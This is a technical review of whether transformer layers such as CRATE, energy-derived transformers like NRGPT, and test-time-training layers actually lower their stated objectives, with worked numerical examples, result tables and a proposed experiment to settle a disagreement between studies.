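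If both groups used the learned matrices as they were, Rᶜ could change even if the tokens and the subspaces stayed the same. Both groups used the software library PyTorch, which by default initialises such a matrix with basis vectors of average length 0.58. If training lengthened them all to 1, each direction with a large singular value would add ½ log 3, or 0.55, to Rᶜ. For six subspaces of 64 dimensions, the total increase could reach 211. R doesn't depend on the basis vectors, so the SRR measure would rise by the same amount.

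The two training methods could affect these lengths differently. Yu and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. At their default settings, weight decay alone would reduce a weight to less than 1% of its starting value by the end of training, so the final length of the basis vectors depends almost entirely on what the network learned. Hu and colleagues list no weight decay, so more of the starting values may survive in their networks. We don't know whether the vectors became longer on CIFAR and shorter on ImageNet, but orthonormalising each basis before computing Rᶜ would stop their lengths from affecting the result.

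### The over-compression conjecture

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation of why training raises the SRR measure. They conjecture that an untrained network compresses its tokens too much in the first few layers and then stays near a local minimum of the objective. This may discard information the classifier needs, so training gradually raises the measure to recover it. They did not measure how much information the layers keep.

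Their idea is plausible because tokens that resemble each other score well on SRR, and the ReLU and attention tend to make tokens more alike even before training. A network that has to distinguish a hundred classes would presumably benefit from reducing some of that similarity.

However, longer tokens, longer basis vectors or a few more non-zero entries would each raise the measure without restoring lost information, so a rise isn't specific evidence for the conjecture.

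R is a better test. If training undoes over-compression, tokens should spread into more directions, and R should rise even when all tokens are rescaled to the same length. If R falls instead, the conjecture is probably wrong, and the omission of R becomes a more likely reason why the studies disagree. One could also initialise several networks with different degrees of similarity between their tokens. If the conjecture is right, the most compressed networks should show the largest rise during training, and their early layers should initially be the worst at preserving image details.

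The conjecture also suggests that holding the measure down during training should hurt accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this by adding the last layer's SRR measure to the training loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose in all four networks, by 0.03 to 0.74 percentage points. When they instead penalised the measure of a randomly chosen layer at each step, accuracy fell in all four, by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

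The first result counts against the conjecture and the second is consistent with it, but both are weak evidence. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 0.35 points, larger than two of the four gains. The last layer is also a poor place to test a conjecture about early layers. When only the second layer was penalised, accuracy rose in all four networks, by between 0.35 and 0.89 points. If over-compression in the early layers were a serious handicap, this penalty should have done harm. But the accuracies don't show how far the penalty lowered the measure, and a mild penalty may leave enough room for training to restore what the network needs.

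### A standard transformer for comparison

In the longer version of their paper, Yu and colleagues also measured Rᶜ and sparsity in a downloaded, pretrained ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They found that it doesn't optimise sparse rate reduction, unlike CRATE, where both terms decrease across the layers.

This suggests that not every trained transformer shows the decline. But ViT-Base differs from CRATE in several ways. It has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and none of them is the natural choice for Uₖ, so Hu and colleagues consider the SRR measure not properly defined for standard transformers.

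Sparsity is just as hard to compare. Because ViT-Base produces almost no exact zeros, Yu and colleagues also used thresholds of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, but results at a fixed threshold change when a layer increases the norm of its tokens. ViT-Base also adds the output of each half-layer to its input, whereas CRATE's ISTA half normalises the tokens and then replaces them. This difference might explain the decline in CRATE, which would leave it unclear whether the attention half compresses anything.

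Yu and colleagues trained two hybrid networks that could help to separate these possibilities, and compared them on classification, object detection and segmentation. One combines CRATE's attention with the ordinary second half of a transformer layer, and the other combines ordinary attention with CRATE's ISTA half. The first would be especially informative about compression, because it has the subspaces that Rᶜ requires but no ISTA half. If Rᶜ fell across its layers as much as in CRATE, attention would be a credible cause. If Rᶜ didn't fall, the decline in CRATE would probably depend on normalisation, the ReLU or the missing skip connection.

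The designers have since made a broader claim than these measurements cover. In the preface to their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues say that residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers achieve better compression "by reducing coding length/rate or gaining information". But in the designers' own test, a standard transformer did not do this, at least as measured by sparse rate reduction. The claim and the test result could both be true if standard transformers lower a different coding rate, or the same one with other subspaces. Testing that requires a coding rate that is defined for a standard transformer independently of the results.

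### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

Since the two studies differ in so many ways, the best approach is to apply both groups' measures to the same networks:

1. Train CRATE-Tiny on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-1K, using the same optimiser, number of tokens and number of updates, and several random starting points for each dataset.
2. Save each network before training and at intervals afterwards.
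3. Run a fixed set of held-out images through every checkpoint and save the tokens after each half-layer.
4. Orthonormalise the bases and compute Rᶜ, R and the share of non-zero entries, both for the tokens as they are and after rescaling them to a common length.
5. Combine these values into each group's measure, then change one choice at a time, such as the place of measurement or the weight of the count.

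Repeating the calculation with the original bases would show how much of any trend comes from their length. A first step that takes less compute would be to apply each group's measure to the other's existing checkpoints, which requires no new training.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The trained network has a higher sum at every layer, but the sum also falls further from first layer to last | One group described the drop and the other the level |
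| The sum falls across an untrained network with the plain count, but not with the share | The number of non-zero entries dominated the results on CIFAR |
| Training lowers Rᶜ, but lowers R by more | Leaving out R made training look better than it was |
| Training raises R, and the early layers preserve more detail | Training undoes over-compression |
| The same measure gives opposite trends on the two datasets | The effect of training depends on the data |

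More than one of these could be true. For example, training might raise the level on both datasets while the number of non-zero entries causes most of the decline in untrained networks.

All five results concern objective curves, so they wouldn't show whether attention itself compresses. Showing that requires a step test of each attention half in trained networks, which neither group reports. The tokens saved in step 3 would be enough to run this test, and including CRATE-C and CRATE-N would show whether the sign of the attention update matters after training.

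## Transformers derived from an energy function

CRATE's attention step can raise its objective because its designers replaced an exact gradient with approximations. Other designs start from an energy function whose exact gradient has the form of attention. The function assigns one number, the energy, to the current state of the tokens, and each layer should lower that number.

The idea goes back to the Hopfield network of 1982, in which binary units repeatedly update one another. As Dai and Du explain, such a network has a global energy if its connections are symmetric, meaning that the connection between any two units has the same weight in both directions. Without symmetry, even two units can cycle. Suppose the first unit copies the second, while the second takes the opposite of the first. If they start at (+1, +1) and the second unit updates first, they pass through (+1, −1), (−1, −1)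 and (−1, +1) and return to (+1, +1), so no energy can decrease at every step.

A network with an energy function can run until it settles. Krotov and colleagues point out that it then no longer matters exactly when the answer is read, whereas an ordinary transformer must produce its answer after a fixed number of layers.

Two earlier papers applied the idea to transformers. Yongyi Yang, David Wipf and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, treated the layers as unrolled optimisation steps. According to *NRGPT*, they used majorisation-minimisation, which builds a simple upper bound that touches the energy at the current point, then moves to the bound's minimum. The proof that ISTA lowers the Lasso objective relies on a bound of this kind. Hoover and colleagues (2023) then built Energy Transformer, which reconstructs the hidden patches of an image by gradient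 descent on a single energy for all the tokens.

### How attention appears in the gradient

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, use an energy that is easy to differentiate. Take one token x and a context of vectors hⱼ that stay fixed. For one attention head with a square matrix A, the energy is

E(x) = −τ log Σⱼ exp(bⱼᵀx / τ), with bⱼ = Ahⱼ

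The temperature τ is a positive constant. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the largest bⱼᵀx, so the energy is low when x points strongly along at least one bⱼ. Its gradient is

∇E(x) = −Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(bⱼᵀx / τ) / Σᵢ exp(bᵢᵀx / τ)

The pⱼ are softmax weights. A gradient step of size ν adds νΣⱼpⱼbⱼ to x, which is attention with a skip connection.

Writing A as W_QᵀW_K gives queries and keys. The score bⱼᵀx is then the inner product of the key W_Khⱼ and the query W_Qx, and the update is νW_Qᵀ Σⱼ pⱼW_Khⱼ. The keys also serve as values, and the transposed query matrix serves as the output matrix. An ordinary head uses separate matrices, W_V and W_O, for these roles.

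For example, let τ = 1, b₁ = (2, 0), b₂ = (0, 1) and x = (1, 0). The scores are 2 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the energy is −2.13. A step of size 0.1 moves x to (1.18, 0.01) and lowers the energy to −2.44.

This energy is concave in x, so it never rises above its tangent, and a gradient step of any size ν > 0 lowers it by at least ν‖∇E(x)‖². But it has no minimum, because in the example the energy keeps falling as x grows along b₁. Designers therefore normalise the tokens or add ½‖x‖² to the energy. With the added term, the gradient becomes x − Σⱼpⱼbⱼ, and a step of size 1 replaces the token with the weighted average. Modern Hopfield networks use this update, which has no skip connection.

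Another energy result about attention is easy to confuse with this one. Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, hold the tokens and their scores sⱼ fixed and vary the attention weights aⱼ. They prove that softmax is the unique minimiser of the free energy

−Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ + τ Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

and that the minimum equals −τ log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ). For the scores 2 and 0, equal weights give −1.69 and softmax gives −2.13. The result holds for every softmax attention head, trained or untrained, whatever its value matrix. It is therefore true that attention weights minimise a free energy, but this doesn't tell us whether the tokens move downhill.

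### What a descent guarantee requires

The feed-forward half of a layer can also have an energy. If W is its first matrix, with rows wₘ, and σ is its nonlinearity, the energy is −Σₘ F(wₘᵀx), where the derivative of F is σ. A gradient descent step on this energy adds a multiple of Wᵀσ(Wx), so the second matrix must be the transpose of the first. For a ReLU, F is half the squared ReLU.

A standard transformer violates most of the conditions for guaranteed descent.

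| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tied matrices in attention and feed-forward | The update no longer follows the energy's gradient | All the matrices are separate |
| The same weights at every step | Each layer lowers a different function | Each layer has its own weights |
| A small enough step | The token overshoots | Training sets the size of the update without a limit |
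| An update that allows for normalisation | A step can lower the energy before normalisation and raise it afterwards | Nothing ties the update to the learned scale |
| One energy for all the tokens | A token's move can raise the energy of others | Each token ignores its effect on the others |

With separate matrices, as with CRATE's free output matrix, training could even reverse the sign of a head's output, so that each attention step moves the token directly up the energy gradient.

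A more lenient test would accept any update equal to a positive definite matrix times the energy-derived one. An ordinary head usually fails this test too. The energy-derived update depends on the context only through the keys, so the values would have to come from the same subspace as the keys. In a model with 768-dimensional tokens and 64-dimensional heads, two independently chosen 64-dimensional subspaces are unlikely to coincide. A trained head could still lower its energy on typical inputs, but its formula doesn't guarantee this.

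Position encodings can cause another violation. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates only the queries and keys, by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. In an energy-derived head, the values would need the same rotations and would then differ for every query, which takes extra memory. Xu and colleagues avoid this memory use with ALiBi, which only adds a distance-dependent number to each score.

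### When all the tokens move at once

Each token appears in its own energy and, as context, in the energies of other tokens. The gradient of the summed energy with respect to a token therefore has two parts. Ordinary attention computes only the first, which comes from the token's own energy, and omits the effect of moving the token on the energies of the tokens that attend to it.

A language model can't include the second part, because each token's update would depend on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. According to *NRGPT*, adding a causal mask to Energy Transformer, so that tokens attend only to earlier ones, removes its guarantee. *NRGPT* instead gives each token its own energy, which depends on that token and the tokens before it.

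When each token has its own energy, a token's energy can rise even if every token takes an exact gradient descent step on its own energy. Suppose two tokens, each a single number, start at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with energies E₁ = ½x₁² and E₂ = −x₁x₂ and a step size of 0.75. The first token moves to 0.5 and the second to 2.5. If the first token had stayed at 2, E₂ would have fallen from −2 to −5, but because both moved, it rises to −1.25. As the steps continue, x₁ shrinks toward 0, x₂ approaches 3 and E₂ rises toward 0.

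A step test on a causal model should therefore report two values for each token, one with the earlier tokens frozen and one with all tokens updating. The first tests the derivation, and the second tests whether the energy falls during a forward pass.

*NRGPT* argues that the tokens nevertheless settle one after another. The first token has no predecessors, so its energy falls steadily. Normalisation keeps the energy bounded, so the first token must eventually stop changing. The second token then has a fixed context and settles in the same way, as does each later token in turn. A token's energy is therefore guaranteed to fall only after its predecessors have settled.

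### One block applied repeatedly

NRGPT applies the same block a fixed number of times, using each output as the next input, so that the energy function is the same at every step. Attention and the feed-forward part act in parallel on the same tokens, because the gradient of a sum of energies is the sum of their gradients.

The update differs from plain gradient descent in its treatment of normalisation. Let g be the normalised token. The block computes

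x ← x − η ∂E/∂g

where η is a matrix that the paper calls the inference rate. Plain gradient descent would use the derivative with respect to x, which also takes account of how g depends on x. Writing Γ for the diagonal matrix of normalisation's learned scales, *NRGPT* proves that this update still lowers the energy, once earlier tokens have settled, if η is a positive multiple of Γ.

A two-dimensional example shows why the condition matters. Let x = (1, −1). Dividing x by the root mean square of its entries and applying scales of 1 and 4 gives g = (1, −4), so the energy 2g₁ − g₂ starts at 6. With η equal to 0.1 times the identity, x moves to (0.8, −0.9) and the energy rises to 6.11. With η = 0.1Γ, x moves to (0.8, −0.6) and the energy falls to 5.66.

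The proof approximates the change in energy by its first-order term, so it covers only small steps. Concavity no longer makes every step size safe, because normalisation keeps g on a curved surface, where a step can overshoot. Without normalisation, η could be any matrix whose symmetric part is positive definite.

The researchers set η to the identity when measuring the energies, assuming that the energy's own weights absorb the learned scales. They trained the model on nested list operations, such as the maximum or median of several integers, and ran it for 30 steps on 64 tokens. Every token ended with a lower energy than it started with. Individual energies rose and fell at first, then decreased steadily once the earlier tokens had begun to settle.

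This matches the theory, and the lower final energies go beyond what the theory guarantees, since E₂ in the two-token example ended higher than it began. What happens in the paper's language models is less clear. They process sequences of 1,024 tokens in 6 or 12 steps, so many late tokens may produce their output before their predecessors have settled. When η is free, descent isn't guaranteed even after the predecessors settle. The paper notes that the models that provably descend don't necessarily perform best.

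Much of the performance gap between NRGPT and an ordinary GPT comes from sharing weights. On web text with tokens of 768 entries, the average validation loss was 2.92 for the ordinary GPT, 3.45 for a recurrent transformer without an energy and 3.47 for NRGPT. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs. However, when all three had about 125 million parameters, their best losses were 2.93, 3.08 and 3.30, so the energy-derived form also increased the loss.

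### Causal energy minimisation

Xu and colleagues use separate weights for each layer. In their causal energy minimisation framework, each token takes a gradient step on an energy whose context is the layer's inputs, held at their original values. If we ignore normalisation, the attention step must lower its own layer's energy because that energy is concave. The next layer has a different energy, defined by its own weights and inputs, so the guarantee applies to one layer at a time.

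Tying the matrices halves the attention parameters and removes a third of the feed-forward parameters. In models with 86 to 162 million parameters, replacing attention with the tied version raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly. Taking a second gradient step within each layer lowered perplexity, and for attention it could bring perplexity below that of the Llama-style baseline. Applying an ordinary attention or feed-forward block twice brought little or no benefit.

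These results suggest that the second step usefully continues the first, but Xu and colleagues report prediction error, not energy. On text, three or more steps gave no consistent further gains. In one set of synthetic regression tasks, the error on new data was 0.0119 with one step, 0.0092 with two, 0.0086 with four and 0.0088 with eight.

They also let each attention head multiply its part of the gradient by a learned matrix, which can break the guarantee. Suppose two heads contribute gradients of 1 and −0.9 for a one-number token, so the total is 0.1 and the token should move down. If the heads multiply their parts by different positive numbers, such as 0.5 and 1, the total becomes −0.4 and the token moves up. In the experiments, these matrices improved performance only marginally.

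The feed-forward part has a more interesting complication. Its energy is

−γᵀφ(Vx), with γ = Wh

where W and V are learned matrices, h is the layer's frozen input and φ acts on each entry. The gradient step gives a gated feed-forward block, in which the entries of γ scale the outputs of the nonlinearity. Some entries of γ are negative, so even with a convex φ, parts of this energy curve upwards and a long step can overshoot. Xu and colleagues briefly tried a variant that uses the signs of γ to make every part curve the same way, as an optimisation method called the concave-convex procedure requires. The models trained successfully but performed worse than those that ignored the sign. The paper reports this in a sentence, without figures.

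The version that ignores the sign still takes an exact gradient step on the original energy and gives up only the stricter curvature condition, so this result does not show that good performance requires abandoning energy descent. The curvature condition limits what a layer can do. If the derivative of φ is a ReLU and v is a row of V, each neuron in the signed variant can only move vᵀx further from zero. Without the sign, a neuron can also move it back toward zero, so the layer can remove a feature as well as amplify it. The training method may also explain the result, because the sign function has no useful derivative and the researchers had to substitute an artificial one.

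### How training changes the energy profile

Training can also stop a layer from lowering its energy by changing a part of the layer that the energy doesn't include. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (May 2026) studies this in a model with continuous depth and so many tokens that only their distribution matters. The tokens lie on a sphere and receive a little random noise. Attention uses the same fixed symmetric matrix at every depth and lowers an energy that favours clustering. Only the feed-forward part is trained, starting from zero, with a loss on the final token distribution and a penalty on large weights.

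In trained networks of this kind, the tokens can pass through three phases across the layers. Attention first gathers them into a cluster, and the energy falls. The cluster then persists through most of the layers, while the energy stays nearly flat. Near the output, the feed-forward part pushes the tokens away from the cluster, and the energy rises.

The proof that this rise can appear after a single gradient step starts with the tokens at the energy's minimum, where they would stay at every depth without training. After the step, the energy gap (the energy minus its minimum) has a lower bound that can grow exponentially towards the output. If small movements of the clustered tokens don't change the loss to first order, the bound is zero and doesn't show that the tokens leave the minimum.

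A loss at the output produces this pattern because attention undoes early changes. Let m be the tokens' distance from the cluster, with energy ½m². In each of ten layers, attention halves m and the feed-forward part then adds a learned number, the push. The loss is ½(m − 1)² at the output, and m and all the pushes start at zero. Every later layer halves the effect of a push, so the gradient for the last layer's push is 512 times that for the first. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives these values:

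| Layer | Push | m after the layer | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.222 |

The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.056, while the energy roughly quadruples with each of the last layers. Attention still lowers the energy as its designers intended, from 0.014 to 0.003 in layer 9, but the push then raises it to 0.056. A step test would pass on the attention half of every layer where the tokens have left the cluster, but would fail on the whole layer.

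A second theorem shows that, with fully optimised weights, the energy gap in a deep enough network is exponentially small except near the input and the output. This is an upper bound, so it limits where an escape can happen but doesn't prove that one does. The theorem assumes that the tokens start out fairly clustered and that the loss can't vary too much relative to the weight penalty. Neither theorem covers the training steps between the first step and the optimum.

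The paper simulates those steps with 64 tokens on a circle, usually at a depth of 80. Without training, the tokens gathered and stayed together. When the loss rewarded an average direction at right angles to the initial cluster, they stayed together until late and then moved as a group. When the loss rewarded representing several words in equal proportion, they dispersed near the output.

At the reference setting, all 20 random seeds produced the three phases. With noise raised to 0.1, the clustering weakened, so no run showed all three, but the late response to the loss still appeared in all 20. Increasing the depth from 40 to 120 lengthened the plateau from 32 to 110 units, but the escape only from 5.3 to 7.6. Most of these runs had no weight penalty, so the penalty can't have delayed the escape. Late layers have larger gradients, which may be enough to explain the delay.

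The paper doesn't test pretrained transformers, whose layers have different weights and whose attention also changes during training. But the mechanism could also occur in them, because it requires only a loss at the output and layers that damp earlier changes.

### Guarantees that survive training

Training can't break a condition that holds for every setting of the weights. If the program uses one stored matrix for both keys and values, no update can make the key and value matrices differ. If it stores two matrices that start out equal, the first update will usually make them different. A condition that depends on the learned weights needs to be checked after training.

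| Property | Built in | Needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The update follows the energy's gradient | One stored matrix serves both roles | Separate matrices, a free η or different multipliers for each head |
| The same energy applies at every depth | One block runs repeatedly | Never holds by design if each layer has its own weights, so each layer needs its own step test |
| A full-sized step lowers the energy | The energy is concave and the context is frozen | Normalisation, gated feed-forward parts or moving context |
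| The whole layer lowers the energy | Every part of the layer comes from the energy | A trained part lies outside it |

When the architecture guarantees that each step lowers the energy, passing the step test mainly confirms that the code is correct. The test would pass at every checkpoint, including the first, so it reveals nothing about what training did. The size of each drop and the distance the tokens still have to move before they settle are more informative, because training can change both without breaking the guarantee.

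## Inferring a layer's function from its design and its weights

Energy-based designs can guarantee a property for every setting of the weights. CRATE's derivation of its layer as a compression step instead assumes properties that its training program doesn't enforce, such as perpendicular subspaces. If training breaks one of these assumptions, the derivation is no longer a reason to believe that the trained layer compresses.

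### Checking the assumptions about the weights

Yu and colleagues assume that the bases Uₖ are orthonormal and nearly perpendicular to each other, and that the dictionary D in the ISTA half is nearly orthogonal. ISTA's descent guarantee also requires a limit on the step size η.

A saved checkpoint is enough to test all of these. The table assumes 384-dimensional tokens and six 64-dimensional subspaces. Wₖ is the part of the output matrix that multiplies the k-th head's output. The last column is for matrices of independent random entries, scaled so that their columns have an average length of 1.

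| Assumption | What to compute | If it holds | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each basis is orthonormal | singular values of Uₖ | all 1 | 0.59 to 1.41 |
| The subspaces are perpendicular | ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖² / 64, after orthonormalising both | 0 | 0.17 |
| The dictionary is orthogonal | singular values of D | all 1 | 0 to 2 |
| The ISTA step is short enough | η times the largest squared singular value of D | at most 1 | 0.4 for η = 0.1 |
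| Each head writes into its own subspace | share of Wₖ's squared size inside subspace k | 1 | 0.17 |

The random column matters for interpreting the heat maps from which Yu and colleagues concluded that the learned subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Each map shows the inner products between all the basis vectors for one layer, after scaling the vectors to length 1.

But two random directions in 384 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.05, which is barely visible on a colour scale up to 1. Random bases would therefore also look nearly perpendicular, but their small overlaps add up. On average, a token inside one random subspace has a sixth of its squared length in each of the other five, or five sixths in total. The derivation requires the sum of a token's projections onto all the subspaces to be close to the token itself. With random bases, the sum differs from the token by a vector about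 1.2 times as long as the token.

The pictures rule out subspaces that share many basis vectors. To show that training made the subspaces more perpendicular than chance, one would need to compare each pair's average overlap with 0.17. Scaling the vectors also hides their lengths, so the pictures can't show whether each basis is orthonormal.

An assumption can also be wrong without weakening the argument much. Yu and colleagues assume that the dictionary D is near-orthogonal, and argue from this that multiplying the tokens by D leaves the coding rate R nearly unchanged. A random D is far from orthogonal, yet it would lower R by only about 30, from about 730, for 196 random tokens of normalised length. It is therefore better to compute R on real tokens, with and without D, than to rely on D's singular values alone.

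The same argument requires the new tokens Z″ to reproduce the old ones, so that DZ″ is close to Z′. This can fail even if D is exactly orthogonal. With η = 0.1, the gradient part of the ISTA step turns Z′ into 0.9Z′ + 0.1DᵀZ′, which reduces the misfit by only 10%, so Z″ is far from a sparse code for Z′ unless D is close to the identity. Inspecting D cannot reveal this failure, because it arises from the layer taking a single short step, so one has to measure the misfit on the tokens themselves.

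### What the free output matrix gives up

In the derived attention half, each head reads the tokens' coordinates in one subspace and writes its result back into the same subspace, scaled by a fixed positive factor. The matrix U therefore fixes where the update goes, its sign and its size. In CRATE, training on labels determines all three through a free matrix W. A head can then read from one subspace and write into another, and a larger W makes a longer step, so there is no separate step size to keep below a limit.

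U still determines which tokens attend to which, and it still defines Rᶜ, but not how the update changes Rᶜ.

Comparing Wₖ with Uₖ entry by entry can partly recover the missing information. A clearly positive cosine would mean the head behaves somewhat like the derived one, and a clearly negative cosine would mean training has reversed its sign. Each matrix has 24,576 entries, so unrelated matrices would typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.006. If the cosine is near zero, only a step test on real tokens can show what the head does to Rᶜ.

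Training can flip the sign of W, so a network retrained with a minus sign in front of the attention update could compute the same outputs as before.

### A layer that does run gradient descent

CRATE's attention half only approximates a gradient step. A stronger test of inferring function from design would use a layer that computes exact gradients of its stated objective, as test-time training layers do. Each of these layers contains a small inner network f whose weights, called fast weights, change while the model processes a sequence. The layer turns every token into a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It then takes a gradient step on an inner loss that measures how badly f maps k to v, and outputs f(q).

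The usual interpretation is that the layer memorises key-value pairs by lowering the inner loss, and that the query retrieves them. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this on two designs in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They used LaCT in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a model that renders a scene from new viewpoints, and ViTTT in an ImageNet classifier.

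Liu and colleagues first took more gradient steps per update at inference, without retraining. The inner loss usually fell, but performance got steadily worse in both the language model and the view-rendering model. This result alone doesn't refute memorisation, because the other weights had adapted to the original number of steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch.

LaCT's inner loss is also a poor measure of memory. The loss is the negative inner product −⟨f(k), v⟩, which keeps falling if f(k) grows past v. For example, let the inner network be f(k) = wk, with w = 1, k = 1, v = 2 and a step size of 0.5. One gradient step raises w to 2, so f(k) equals v and the loss is −4. A second step raises w to 3 and lowers the loss to −6, although f(k) now exceeds v. LaCT limits this growth by normalising the fast weights, but a lower inner loss still need not mean more accurate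 recall.

In the more telling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch with the inner update reversed, so that every inner step went up the gradient, both in training and in use. The inner loss consistently rose, yet the models performed about as well as the original models. The table includes some of their other changes to the layer.

| Inner update | Perplexity, language | Image fidelity in decibels, new views | Accuracy, ImageNet |
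|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Descent, with keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Descent in the last inner layer only | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Reduced to plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Lower perplexity is better, and higher is better in the other two columns.

### How a learned projection absorbs the sign

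The layer computes each value v by multiplying a token by a learned matrix, and training can reverse that matrix's sign. With the inner-product loss, reversing the sign of v also reverses the sign of the loss and all its gradients. Gradient ascent with −v and gradient descent with v therefore change the fast weights identically, as the one-weight example shows.

| | Descent, v = 2 | Ascent, v = −2 |
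|---|---|---|
| Inner loss before the step | −2 | 2 |
| Weight after the step | 2 | 2 |
| Inner loss after the step | −4 | 4 |
| Output for a query q | 2q | 2q |

The two layers give the same output for every query, although the inner loss falls in one and rises in the other. Whether the loss falls or rises therefore depends only on the sign convention for v, and can't explain why the layer works.

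This holds for inner networks of any depth. If only the inner loss uses the values, and their matrix starts with random entries that are as likely to be positive as negative, then every descent run has an equally likely ascent run with identical outputs throughout training. The differences between the first two rows of results would then be chance variation between runs, so ascent's better perplexity wouldn't mean that ascent is better.

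The experiment refutes the claim that the layer needs to lower its stated loss to perform its function. But it doesn't show that the layers store nothing, because an ascent layer that has learned to reverse its values stores the same associations as a descent layer.

Absorption also depends on the loss. With the squared error ½‖f(k) − v‖², descent in the one-weight example multiplies the old weight by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before adding the new value, so old content fades. Ascent multiplies it by 1.5, which would make the old weight 58 times as large after ten tokens. Reversing v does not prevent this growth. Both designs that Liu and colleagues tested use the inner-product loss, so their ascent results may not carry over to layers that use the squared error.

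Replacing queries with keys is weaker evidence than reversing the gradient. Liu and colleagues argue that this replacement should badly disrupt a retrieval system. But CRATE uses the same matrix for queries, keys and values and still classifies images well, so a network can learn to work without separate queries.

### The equivalence to linear attention and its limits

Liu and colleagues propose linear attention as a better description of these layers. Linear attention omits the softmax and keeps a running sum of the products kᵀv, with vectors written as rows. It multiplies each query q by that sum, so each value's weight in the output is the inner product of q and that value's key k.

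To see the connection, write the inner network as f(x) = φ(x)W, where W is now its last layer and φ is everything before it. By the chain rule, the gradient of any inner loss with respect to W is φ(k)ᵀ times the gradient with respect to the output f(k). Each descent step therefore adds one product to W. After tokens 0 to t, the output is

oₜ = φₜ₊₁(qₜ)(W₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

where gᵢ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to f(kᵢ), times the step size. The subscripts on φ show which version of the earlier inner layers the formula uses. This has the form of linear attention, with φₜ₊₁(qₜ) as the query, φᵢ(kᵢ) as the keys and gᵢ as the values. For the inner-product loss, gᵢ is just the value v times the step size.

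The theorem requires the last inner layer to be linear and have no bias, and the layer to take one gradient step per token. Liu and colleagues extend it to gradient descent with momentum. They don't cover test-time training that uses the final task loss as its inner loss.

Even under these conditions, the layer can be much more complicated than ordinary linear attention. If the earlier inner layers also change, φ depends on all the tokens so far. With a squared error, each gᵢ depends on what the layer has already stored. If the layer normalises W after every step, W is no longer a simple sum.

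The derivation for LaCT also has a gap. LaCT passes each accumulated gradient through an orthogonaliser, a nonlinear operation that makes the singular values of a matrix nearly equal. With momentum, the accumulated gradient is a sum of terms, but the derivation applies the orthogonaliser to each term separately, which gives a different result. In one dimension, for example, the orthogonaliser keeps only the sign, so 3 and −1 give +1 if one adds them first, but 0 if one takes the signs first.

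The equivalence is an identity between formulas, so the layer both takes gradient steps on its inner loss and computes a form of linear attention. The more useful description is the one that better predicts what happens when someone changes the layer.

Interpreting the layer as linear attention suggested that updating only its last inner layer should be enough, and doing so gave the best results on all three tasks. Reducing the layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity by only 0.37 over the original design. Most components that designers had added to improve memorisation mattered little, though removing the orthogonaliser raised the language model's perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80.

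Another experiment shows how much absorption depends on the surrounding weights. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention layers of a small image classifier, which had used softmax attention and reached 72.05% accuracy, and kept all its other weights. They then trained either the new weights alone or the whole network.

| Replacement for softmax attention | Only new weights trained | Whole network trained |
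|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, no new weights | 3.71% | 63.30% |
| Linear attention with learned projections | 24.39% | 66.23% |
| Test-time training, one inner layer with a gate | 61.95% | 67.59% |
| Test-time training, two inner layers | 65.98% | 68.14% |

The first row had nothing to train in the frozen condition, so the second is the fairer comparison. It has the same number of new weights as the test-time-training rows, 0.3 million, but performs far worse when the old weights are frozen. When all the weights are trained, its gap to the two-layer version shrinks from about 42 points to 2. A layer's formula can therefore have a large effect on performance when the other weights are frozen but very little when they can compensate, so experiments that retrain all the weights will tend to make designs look interchangeable.

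### Does the stated objective matter to CRATE's accuracy?

Hu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of CRATE and its variants, adding two versions whose output matrix never changes.

| Network | Output matrix | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | derived | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-Fix | random, never trained | 80.73% | |
| CRATE-N | derived, sign reversed | 81.52% | 55.11% |
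| CRATE-Identity | identity | 83.18% | |
| CRATE-T | derived, transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | free | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Hu and colleagues see the improvement from CRATE-C to CRATE-N as a sign that following the objective more faithfully helps the network generalise. The other results in the table weaken this interpretation. A fixed random matrix does almost as well as CRATE-N, and the identity and the transpose do better, although none of these is derived from the objective. The derived matrix may be an unusually bad choice for some other reason, such as lengthening the tokens within their own subspaces, in which case almost any change would help.

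CRATE's lead over CRATE-T may be partly due to its larger size. Its free matrices add 1.77 million parameters to the 3.94 million in each of the other models, an increase of 45%.

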